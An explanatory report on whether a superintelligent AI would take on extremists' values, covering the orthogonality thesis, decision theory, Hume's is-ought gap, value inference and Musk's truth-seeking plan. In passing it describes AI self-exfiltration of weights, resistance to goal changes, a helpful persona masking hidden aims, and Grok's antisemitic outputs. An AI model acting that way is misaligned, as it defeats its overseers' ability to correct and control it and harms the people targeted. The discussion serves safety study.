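# Would a superintelligent AI adopt the values of human extremists? Intelligence, information and the source of an AI's goals

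## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Whether such a system would have good or terrible values is an open question in philosophy and AI safety research. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from enormous collections of human text, including some writing by racial supremacists, religious terrorists and defenders of mass purges. A superintelligent successor would presumably know all the manifestos, sermons and forum threads, as well as the memoirs of people who joined extremist movements and people who left them. The question here is whether it would come to share the extremists' values or recognize what is wrong with them.

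An AI's values might come from something other than its knowledge and intelligence, and it might use both to pursue them. Two common guesses about extremism assume otherwise. Some people fear that an AI that has read every manifesto could become a fanatic, as a lonely teenager might after a year on the wrong forums. This assumes that knowledge instils values in whoever has it. Others expect the AI to reject extremist creeds because it would be clever enough to spot their forged quotations and rigged statistics, which assumes that intelligence picks out good values. On either view, anyone who knew what the AI knew and how intelligent it was could work out its values.

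The Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) places this question in a long line of Western speculation about what gods, angels or extraterrestrials would value and what they would think of us. AI differs because people will build it, so they can partly control how its values form.

### Intelligence and goals

In this report, "superintelligence" means an AI system that vastly exceeds all humans. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else, but a system that outdid leading scientists, programmers, generals and negotiators at their own work would. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) also use "superintelligence" in this strict sense, and use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. No one has built a superintelligence,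 but some of the people who build AI take the prospect seriously. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to the human level.

"Intelligence" needs more care, because in everyday speech it often includes good judgement about what is worth wanting. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) leaves out that judgement and uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends are. A swindler who reads his victims accurately and plans ahead is intelligent in this instrumental sense, and so is a good surgeon. Bostrom borrows an example from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday.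 The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but holds that the man need not be unintelligent. He could still plan well around his preference, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

The narrow definition of intelligence, which leaves out values, is better here because the broad one would settle the question in advance. If "intelligent" partly meant having decent values, a superintelligence would reject extremism by definition, and we would have learned nothing about any machine. A system that planned superbly and had vile aims would still be possible, but we would have to call it something other than intelligent.

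A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. A parent has the final goal of a sick child recovering and the instrumental goal of getting money for medicine. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, would want more computers only as a means to calculate more digits. New information affects the two kinds of goal differently. A politician who repeats racist slogans purely to win votes will drop them after learning that they lose votes. It is much less clear what fact would lead a colleague who wants racial domination for its own sake to give up that goal.

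Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* observes that a person can be an excellent driver and not want to go anywhere you care about. It also describes an AI that understands human happiness completely but wants only to make tiny titanium cubes, and goes on making them. This example assumes that full understanding could leave an agent unmoved, which some philosophers doubt.

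### Extremist values and bad actors

"Extremist" has no settled definition, and governments that try to write one draw criticism. In March 2024 the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* described extremism as the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy the rights of others, to overturn parliamentary democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" for either. Groups that ministers judge extremist lose access to grants, meetings and public appointments. New Humanist's *The dangers of defining "extremism"* (2024) reports that the lawyer Adam Wagner thought the "permissive environment" clause vague enough to chill free speech, and that Miriam Cates, a leading figure in the New Conservatives group, doubted that a democracy could write a robust legal definition. The Conversation's *Michael Gove's extremism definition* predicted that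 the new wording would prove as contentious as the old.

"Extremist" is hard to define partly because people often use it for whatever is far from the mainstream. By that definition, a movement stops being extremist when it takes over the state, even if its beliefs haven't changed. The definition is even less useful for an AI, which has no obvious mainstream of its own.

In *Extremism* (2018), J. M. Berger instead defines extremism by the content of the belief. An extremist believes that his own group cannot, under any circumstances, succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Disapproving of a religion is not extremist, but demanding the arrest of all its adherents is. A war need not be extremist, but a genocidal war is. The Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the United States were also extremist, even though the authorities wrote them.

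"Extremist values" here means, roughly, final goals that call for the domination or destruction of some group, or that accept it for the sake of a cause. Examples are a racially pure homeland and a classless society whose founders have decided in advance that an entire class must die for it. Abolishing the monarchy does not count, however few people want it. This definition is narrower than Berger's, which includes even verbal attacks as "hostile action". It is also wider in one way, because Berger requires the believer to belong to an in-group, and an AI might not have one.

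Berger's condition that the hostility be unconditional is useful because it distinguishes extremism from another danger. Bostrom argues that the pi-calculating AI might destroy humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way, since people could threaten it and are made of matter it could use. But its goal would not refer to any group of people, and in different circumstances it would have no reason to harm them. Such an AI would be dangerous without being extremist, so even a proof that a superintelligence would never become extremist would not show that it was safe.

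A bad actor is a person or group that wants to use or shape an AI for seriously harmful ends. Some bad actors hold extremist values, such as a sect that trains its own model to help exterminate unbelievers. Others are motivated by money and may have no ideology, such as a gang that wants an AI to shut down hospitals for ransom.

### How developers make a language model

A superintelligence might be nothing like a language model, but language models are the systems researchers can test, and how developers make them determines where extremist values could get in. *The persona selection model*, a short piece from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown" through training. Nobody writes their values in as lines of code. Training grows a neural network, a web of simple processing units, by changing its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between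 the units.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the network to predict what comes next in each document. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether that is a recipe or a racist tract.

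Predicting text well requires many other abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer paper behind Anthropic's piece, points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of long multiplication. It also describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue that story plausibly, a network has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts a terrorist's manifesto well must represent the terrorist's grievances and aims. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

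Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and a character, the Assistant, and adjust the model's weights to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want. They may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies the model produces and penalises bad ones. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly refines one of the many personas that pretraining made available, and that persona's traits explain much of the assistant's behaviour.

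They are unsure how complete the account is. The network behind the persona might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to further them, or it might be more like a simulation engine with no aims. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues firmly for the pessimistic view that the pleasant manner is a mask with something unknown and not very human behind it. If that is right, a model's answers, whether kind or hateful, are poor evidence about its values.

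After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but text can still change how it behaves. A company that builds a product on the model can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. The company might instruct the model to act as a patient maths tutor or as a recruiter for a violent movement, though post-training may have taught the model to refuse the second role. Developers can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory to make an agent, a system that works through many steps toward a goal a user has typed in.

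No file lists the model's final goals, and some people doubt that it has any. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it makes sense to talk about goals even for current systems. They ask doubters to suppose that the future AI in question is a goal-directed agent, since developers have strong incentives to build agents.

### Four routes to extremist values

Most people imagine that an AI would adopt extremist values by reading extremist material and absorbing the values along with the information. For a language model, "reading" can mean two things. In pretraining, the text changes the model's weights, so reading is a kind of training, but it trains the model to predict the text, not to act on it. In ordinary use, the document is only part of the conversation, and the weights don't change.

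The page on humans in the training data offers an analogy for pretraining. An actress learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. She does not become drunk by doing this, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. The analogy shows the difference between predicting a person and being one, but it is too favorable to the AI. Being drunk makes anyone worse at careful prediction, while hating a minority need not make anyone worse at predicting people who hate that minority. The need to predict accurately, which keeps the actress sober, might therefore not keep a network free of hateful values.

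An extremist could also persuade an AI through argument. A user might spend weeks telling an agent that one nation's existence threatens everyone else's, until the agent accepts the conclusion and acts on it. Persuasion of this sort usually appeals to something the listener already cares about. "These people are a danger to your children" works on somebody who loves their children, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a machine.

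Training can change an AI's values without anyone intending it. For example, a company might reward a model for keeping users' attention, when expressing contempt for some out-group does that very well. The rewards would strengthen whatever in the model produced the contempt, even though no employee wanted a bigoted model and no argument had persuaded the model to become one.

Finally, a builder or user can choose a model's values on purpose. A movement with its own model might train it on doctrine and reward it for loyalty, while a user with fewer resources might write a system prompt. A deliberate builder may use the same methods as a careless company that produces a bigoted model by accident. The difference in intention still matters a great deal in practice, because better training methods would help the company avoid its mistake but would also help the movement get the fanatical model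 it wants.

### Adoption and misuse

An AI can help an extremist without sharing the extremist's values. In this report, adoption means that the AI itself has harmful final goals, and misuse means that an AI without such goals serves someone who has them. Shah and colleagues draw a similar line based on which party has the bad intent. They call it misuse when a user instructs an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes, such as by helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure, and misalignment when the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

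Both of their definitions use the developer's intentions as the standard, which works only if the developer is decent. When extremists build the AI, it can do terrible things that its developer intended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this point using the technical meaning of "aligned". An AI is aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, so an aligned AI will pursue malicious ends if those people are malicious. They argue that deliberate misuse on a catastrophic scale requires an AI aligned well enough for its operators to control it.

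One way to distinguish adoption from misuse is to ask what the AI would do if the bad actor changed his mind. An AI whose final goal was to serve him would stop when he told it to, but one that had adopted his cause would have reason to continue without him. It would also have reason to resist changes to its goals, because with different goals it would stop serving the cause. Before he changed his mind, the victims might notice no difference. The distinction matters for prevention because keeping dangerous people away from a capable AI can stop misuse, but does nothing about an AI that already has their values.

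Some cases will be mixed. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle its own weights away from the developer. A model running under a fanatic's system prompt is also hard to classify. Its answers may read exactly like a believer's while the instructions are in place, and only removing them would show whether the model still had any of the believer's values.

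## Why the same information can serve opposite goals

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, separates an agent's beliefs from its goals. It represents beliefs as probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how likely the agent thinks each possible state of the world is. It represents goals as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To judge an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. The total is the act's expected utility, and a rational agent picks the act for which it is highest. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), where a is an act, s is a state of the world and the sum runs over all states.

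Two agents who agree about every fact can still want opposite things. Suppose a relief officer has to decide whether to send a convoy of sick refugees over a mountain pass tonight or keep it in camp. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the pass is clear and a 0.4 probability that a militia is waiting there. If the pass is clear, ten people who would otherwise die will reach a hospital in time. If the militia is there, it will kill ten people who would otherwise live. Her utility function counts lives, so sending the convoy has a utility of +10 if the pass is clear and −10 if the militia is there, while keeping it in camp has a utility of 0 either way. The expected utility of sending it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, so she sends it.

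A colleague in the same office secretly supports the militia and wants the refugees dead. He has read the same reports and assigns the same probabilities, but his utility function is −U. Sending the convoy has an expected utility of −2 for him, so he would keep it in camp.

| | Pass clear (0.6) | Militia waiting (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer sends the convoy | +10 | −10 | 2 |
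| Officer keeps it in camp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colleague sends the convoy | −10 | +10 | −2 |
| Colleague keeps it in camp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a scout can find out for certain, before anyone decides, whether the pass is clear. The officer would send the convoy if it is and keep it in camp if it isn't, which gives her an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Without the scout she could expect only 2, so the information is worth 4 to her. Her colleague would do the reverse, which gives him an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, against 0 without the scout. The information is therefore worth 4 to him as well, even though the two will disagree about what to do whatever the scout finds.

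The scout's information has the same value for both colleagues because they favour opposite acts before the scout returns. If the militia is at the pass, both have chosen badly by their own standards and by the same margin. With more than two options, the information could be more valuable to one colleague than to the other, but neither would ever have a reason to turn down free and accurate information of this kind.

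The same is true of imperfect evidence. Suppose the scout is right 80 per cent of the time and reports that the militia is there. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of any state s after a piece of evidence e: P(s|e) = P(e|s) × P(s) / P(e). A correct report of an ambush had a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and a false alarm had a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the probability of an ambush rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Sending the convoy is now worth about −4.5 to the officer, who decides to keep it in camp, and about +4.5 to her colleague, who decides it should go. The report has changed both their minds, but they are still opposed. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities but does not contain U, so applying it does not change U.

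Decision theory also gives no grounds for calling the colleague irrational. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. If a set of preferences meets all the conditions, reversing every preference produces another set that meets them.

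This is an idealised picture. Few people have anything as tidy as a utility function, and a neural network may not store its knowledge and goals separately, so training that adds knowledge could also change the goals. Only experiments can show how much this happens. But if a mind does keep the two separate, it can learn everything there is to know without changing its final goals.

### Is, ought and the genie

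David Hume noticed a related gap in the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly start saying how things ought to be, without explaining the step. A conclusion that contains an "ought" needs a premise that contains one. The fact that a militia holds the pass does not by itself imply that anyone should keep the convoy in camp. It does imply this if we add the premise that the refugees ought to live, but if weAdd instead that they ought to die, it implies that the convoy should set out.

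Extremist writing contains many claims about what people should do, but an AI can learn these as facts about the writers. An AI that reads a manifesto calling for the destruction of a people learns that the writer wanted this and what reasons he gave. It can know all of that and want the opposite without contradicting itself. It can likewise learn what a sermon against hatred urges without sharing the preacher's values. A reader with no values of its own could learn a great deal from such texts about what people have valued, but nothing in them would oblige it to take a side.

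Some philosophers think the gap between "is" and "ought" can be crossed. John Searle argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars" in ordinary circumstances, it follows that Jones ought to pay. The usual reply is that the argument works only for people who already accept the practice of promising. An anthropologist can report that a man owes his uncle a goat by his tribe's rules without thinking the man ought to hand it over. A superintelligence could likewise report what human morality requires without accepting any of it.

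Hume's point is about logic, though, and minds do not change only by deduction. Someone who sees a photograph of a famine may send money without having derived anything from it. So the gap cannot by itself rule out that information would move an AI's goals by some other route. (Whether a belief that something is wrong can motivate an agent on its own is a separate dispute, which has a later section to itself.)

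Philosophers also describe beliefs and goals as having opposite directions of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his notes. But if the man's own list says butter, he should go back to the shop rather than change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's notes and goals are like the shopping list, so a mismatch with the world is a reason to change a belief, but a reason to change the world when it involves a goal. A fanatic who learns that the people he hates are thriving therefore has a reason, given his goal, to do more to harm them.

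The AI safety slogan for this distinction is Rob Bensinger's "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that programmers have to give an AI its first goals while it is still too weak to explain to them what they really meant. Once it is intelligent enough to know exactly what they meant and predict how horrified they will be, it will use the goals it already has to decide whether that matters. It could rewrite itself to share their values, but only if it had some reason to want to. Bensinger was answering people who thought the problem would solve itself, because an AI that misunderstands what we want would be too stupid to be dangerous, and one that understands could simply be told to do what we mean.

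Bensinger had in mind programmers who write a goal into the machine by hand, but developers do not build language models that way. They pretrain the model first, so by the time they start to shape an assistant's behaviour, the model can already distinguish kindness from cruelty well enough to write convincingly about both. Developers can then try to train it to act on ideas it already has. This weakens the argument about timing, but the distinction between knowing and caring still holds, because developers have to choose which of those ideas the model should act on, and a white supremacist with the same base model could choose others.

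### What information can change

Information changes a lot of what agents want, most clearly their instrumental goals. A politician who drops his racist slogans because they lose votes still wants to win, and would have a reason to bring them back if they became popular again.

Other hostile goals depend on a false belief. During the Black Death, townspeople in many parts of Europe massacred Jews whom they accused of poisoning the wells. A townsman might have joined in because he loved his children and believed the story. If he had known that a bacterium caused the plague, he would have loved his children just as much, but he would have thought the poisoning story almost certainly false. He would then have had no reason to hate his Jewish neighbours or kill them.

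The optimistic view is right that a superintelligence would be very hard to fool about wells, forged documents or crime statistics, so any version of extremism that depends on such mistakes would have little hold on it. But it is uncertain how much extremism depends on them. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* purported to record a Jewish plan for world domination, and *The Times* of London exposed it as a fabrication in 1921. Three years later Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's future propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that he thought the *Protocols* were a forgery but believed in their inner truth. Correcting the facts did not weaken his hatred, because it did not depend on them. Berger's definition of extremism, which involves hostility that no circumstances can lift, fits Goebbels much better than it fits the townsman.

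True information can also lead an agent to cause harm. The pi-calculating AI has no ill will toward anyone, but the better it understood how people could interfere with its work, the more reason it would see to get rid of them.

Some goals are defined by something the agent has yet to discover. A person who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has such a goal, and so would an AI that wanted to do what its makers would ask for if they were better informed. The relief officer's table can represent such an agent if s1 stands for "sending the convoy is right" and s2 for "sending the convoy is wrong". A discovery about morality, if there are such discoveries, would then affect the agent just as news about the pass affects the officer. From outside, the agent's values would seem to improve as it learned, although its utility function would have stayed the same. An agent that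 wanted to do whatever is wrong could use the same discoveries.

The blogger Scott Alexander hopes for something like this in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He imagines a future AI that starts with mostly good principles and reasons its way to better ones, much as people who believed in kindness and freedom but accepted slavery saw the contradiction and gave slavery up. He suggests that a written constitution might tell the AI to be moral in the sense that human literature gives the word, and then to work out what that idea would point to if we were smarter and more honest with ourselves. He doesn't think developers should start with this approach, because they would get it wrong. The outcome in his example also depends on which belief people give up. A slaveholder who notices that slavery conflicts with kindness can remove the contradiction by freeing his slaves or by deciding,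 as plenty of slaveholders did, that kindness was only ever meant for people like himself.

These cases help to explain why so many people expect knowledge to bring good values. Nearly everyone we argue with loves somebody, fears pain and wants other people's respect. When two such people disagree about immigration, for example, much of their disagreement may be about what immigration does, and better evidence can bring them together. The evidence then seems to have given them their values, although they already shared most of them. We seldom notice these shared values because we seldom meet anyone without them, but a machine need not have them.

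### What human behaviour says about human values

A mathematical result complicates the assumption that a superintelligence would at least know what humans value, whatever it did with that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and tries to infer what the person wants. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Someone who does badly at chess may want to win but play poorly, or she may be letting her nephew beat her.

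Armstrong and Mindermann's model has three parts. A policy, π, lists what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she values it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of her skill and biases. Any pair of planner and reward function for which p(R) = π accounts for her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and can predict everything she will do.

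This does not help, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. Perfect predictions of a person's behavior are therefore compatible with every possible account of what she values. An AI that tried to serve her using only these predictions could do terribly, because whatever it did, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some candidate for her true values.

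When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that a person values nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that she values precisely whatever she is doing at each moment, and so never makes a mistake. An explanation can also be reversed. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, then the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) and needs only a few more symbols to write down.

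In the convoy example, an observer who watches the relief officer may conclude that she wants to save refugees and is good at choosing means. Her behaviour fits equally well with wanting them dead and systematically picking the worst available way to kill them. Her colleague behaved differently because he had the opposite goal and the same competence, but reversing the competence as well would produce her behaviour again. We find the second reading ridiculous, but we could not rule it out from her actions, even with a longer record of them.

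Armstrong and Mindermann argue, more tentatively, that an account of a person's behaviour that we would recognise as sensible is complicated. It has to specify exactly how much each bias changes her choices. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get such details right. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, even though cultures disagree about this and one person can change her mind from one day to the next. This requires assumptions about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and describe the result as an instance of Hume's gap.

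The result matters here because the human record includes massacres as well as hospitals. A superintelligence would know about both, and could ask which of them are lapses from what people really value. Most people would say that the killers were deluded, frightened or corrupted by power, and that the massacres don't reflect what humanity values. I think that's right, but it assumes a view about which motives are central and which are distortions. An AI needs some such view before it can infer what humans value from the record.

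An obvious reply is that people also say what they value, at enormous length. Strictly speaking, this doesn't escape the theorem, because speech is behaviour, and the reversed explanation can treat a person as someone who always misreports her own wishes. It is still a good reply in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that humans judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share normative assumptions. Human text is full of those judgements, and current language models have picked up a working version of the assumptions along with our language. Asked whether a man who slipped on the ice wanted to fall over, a current model says he didn't, and it does nearly as well with harder questions about guilt, grief and temptation.

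Some people go further and argue that we should worry less about the genie, because assistants built on these models not only understand our intentions but usually carry them out. Others answer that they always expected a capable AI to understand us, and were unsure what it would care about. The good behaviour of present assistants is real evidence that training can connect understanding to action, at least in systems of this kind. It does not suggest that understanding alone is enough to produce this behaviour. The base model has almost all of the assistant's knowledge of human values, but it will continue a racist tract as readily as it will continue a recipe.

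### Would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

Elon Musk has suggested avoiding this problem by making the pursuit of truth an AI's goal. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, he said that a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI would probably be on humanity's side because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming in a morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, and SpaceX's prospectus that year, in the version ChainCatcher published, still described xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a truth-seeking model.

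Musk gave his fullest recent defence of the idea in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe must avoid delusions, because mistakes about physics lead to failure, as when a rocket with a design error blows up. Understanding also requires minds, so the AI would want intelligence and consciousness to spread. And since it would be curious about everything, it would rather watch humanity develop than be left with a lot of rocks. Musk presented this as a way to improve the odds of a good outcome, not to guarantee one. He also said that humans could not expect to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, which means they would have to rely entirely on its values for protection.

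Patel objected that Nazi and Soviet physicists had made real discoveries. They sought the truth about nature, and nobody would want them to become more and more powerful as a result. Musk replied that a scientist who is stuck in a system need not believe in it, and gave the example of Wernher von Braun, whom he said the Nazis had put on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of building weapons. (The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but released him after about two weeks.)

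Patel called Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi, but Heisenberg never joined the party. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark would have been better examples, since both won the Nobel Prize in physics and both publicly backed Hitler in the 1920s. Musk could have used them too, because they went on to reject Einstein's relativity as "Jewish physics", so their fanaticism made them worse at science. That gives some support to the idea that a relentless truth-seeker would have trouble staying a Nazi of their sort, though it would not have this trouble with a Nazi programme that accepted correct physics.

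For example, von Braun's V-2 flew whatever he privately believed, and it killed people in London and Antwerp. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes that regimes like Nazi Germany were largely content for their physicists to care about getting the rockets to fly and leave the targets to others. Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier". Testing against reality can show whether a rocket will reach its target, but it can't show whether the target should be a city.

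The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that "truth-seeking" can also mean two things. People usually want the truth because it helps them get something else, but a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them for the sake of knowing. If an AI seeks truth as a means, we can't infer its goals from its truth-seeking. Both people in the relief office would have paid up to 4 for the scout's report, and the one who wanted the refugees dead would have been as rigorous as the one who wanted them alive.

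If an AI seeks truth for its own sake, then curiosity is its final goal, and people could fare badly under it. Alexander points out in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies seldom fare well. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might learn what it wanted from a few thousand dissections and some simulations. After a thousand years of studying us, it might well want to study something else.

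Musk's comparison of people with rocks does not answer this objection. People are more interesting than rocks, but an AI that could rearrange the solar system would have many other options, and we would be safe only if we were more interesting than all of them. When Patel raised the possibility of robots, Musk said that a few more identical robots would add very little. Patel then pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. Thezvi adds that the goal of understanding might even count against us, because an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could most easily be sure of the answer if humanity went nowhere.

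Developers would also have to get the goal into the machine. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, but has actually learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it destroys the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. He writes that every AI company faces this difficulty, but he expects parts of Musk's plan to make it harder to overcome. Developers can use ordinary office work to test an AI that follows orders long before anyone builds a superintelligence, but he isn't sure what use a maximally curious AI would be in an office.

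Grok is a small example of how hard it is to control an AI's goals. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes what happened after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations, and Musk complained that the problem lay deeper in the model and that changes to the system prompt had not fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend. It is fair evidence for that, but we can't infer much from it about what a truly curious superintelligence would do, because Grok was clearly not one.

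Musk no longer seems to rely on curiosity alone. In the interview with Patel, he said he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness, which is an instruction about what to value. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he went further later in 2026, telling *Tablet* magazine that he wanted to imbue AI with American values, among them freedom of thought, freedom of action and reward according to merit. He remarked that these values "are not worldwide". In 2023 he had hoped to avoid choosing whose morality to give an AI, but here he chooses values that he and many other people like. He would not have to put them in if an AI could find them by studying the universe.

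## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known denial that intelligence by itself leads to good values. Bostrom stated it in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular ("orthogonal") axes, and claims that nearly every point on it represents an agent that could exist. An AI that could outthink every living scientist might want to cure malaria, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay (his example) or to exterminate a people.

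Bostrom also limits the thesis to "more or less" any intelligence and any goal, because he accepts a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A thermostat with the United Nations Charter saved on its chip does not have the aims of the United Nations, because the text has no effect on what the thermostat does. Other combinations would be unstable, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself.

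These exceptions do not rule out an extremist superintelligence. Destroying a people is a simple goal, and humans of ordinary intelligence have held it. The closest to an exception is a creed that is hostile to technology itself. Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign to bring down industrial society. A superintelligence with his aim would eventually have to destroy itself, but it would have good reason to bring down the rest of industrial society first.

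Bostrom finds some support for the thesis in Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI could discover that genocide is wrong and commit it anyway, because it had no desire to avoid doing wrong. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong.

Even if believing genocide to be wrong gives an AI some motivation to avoid it, a strong enough desire for a racially pure homeland might outweigh that motivation, just as a man who sincerely believes he should stop drinking may pour another whisky. An AI might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming the belief. Bostrom adds that fully grasping moral facts, if there are any, might take some faculty that planning and prediction do not need. Or engineers might be able to build a system in which nothing works like a human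 belief or desire, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

The overriding desire is the most persuasive of these, because we all know people like the whisky drinker. The essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that developers can't simply program a desire into an AI that they train. That is a good reason to doubt that developers could reliably give an AI a desire they chose, but Bostrom's argument only requires that an AI could have an overriding desire. It is harder to believe that a superintelligence would never form moral beliefs, since it would know every argument that has ever convinced a human being. Bostrom would have to say that it could follow all of those arguments, and predict exactly whom they would convince, without being convinced itself. Nobody knows enough about minds like the alien system to say whether they are possible.

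### Could anyone build such a mind?

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) contains a longer defence of the thesis. Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could do little to pursue it, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence cause the trouble that Bostrom noticed. Armstrong sets these exceptions aside and argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any other goal could exist in theory, that they could exist physically, and that people could probably build them.

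For the theoretical part, he uses AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It updates those weights as it observes the world, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The definition doesn't specify what the reward is for, so it works with any goal whose achievement we can measure. No agent collects more reward than AIXI, give or take a fixed amount, whether the reward is for curing diseases or for spreading them.

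No computer could ever run AIXI, so Armstrong next asks what could exist in our universe. He imagines giving an agent like AIXI the task of designing a real machine that would pursue its goal as effectively as possible. If the design works, such a machine can exist, even though its designer can't. Anyone who denies this for a particular goal has to believe that no efficient machine could have that goal. It would follow that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to succeed. It would also follow that no well-resourced society could pursue the goal effectively itself, because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm. This is very hard to believe about extremist goals, because Nazi Germany organised a genocide with railway timetables, population registers and industrial chemistry.

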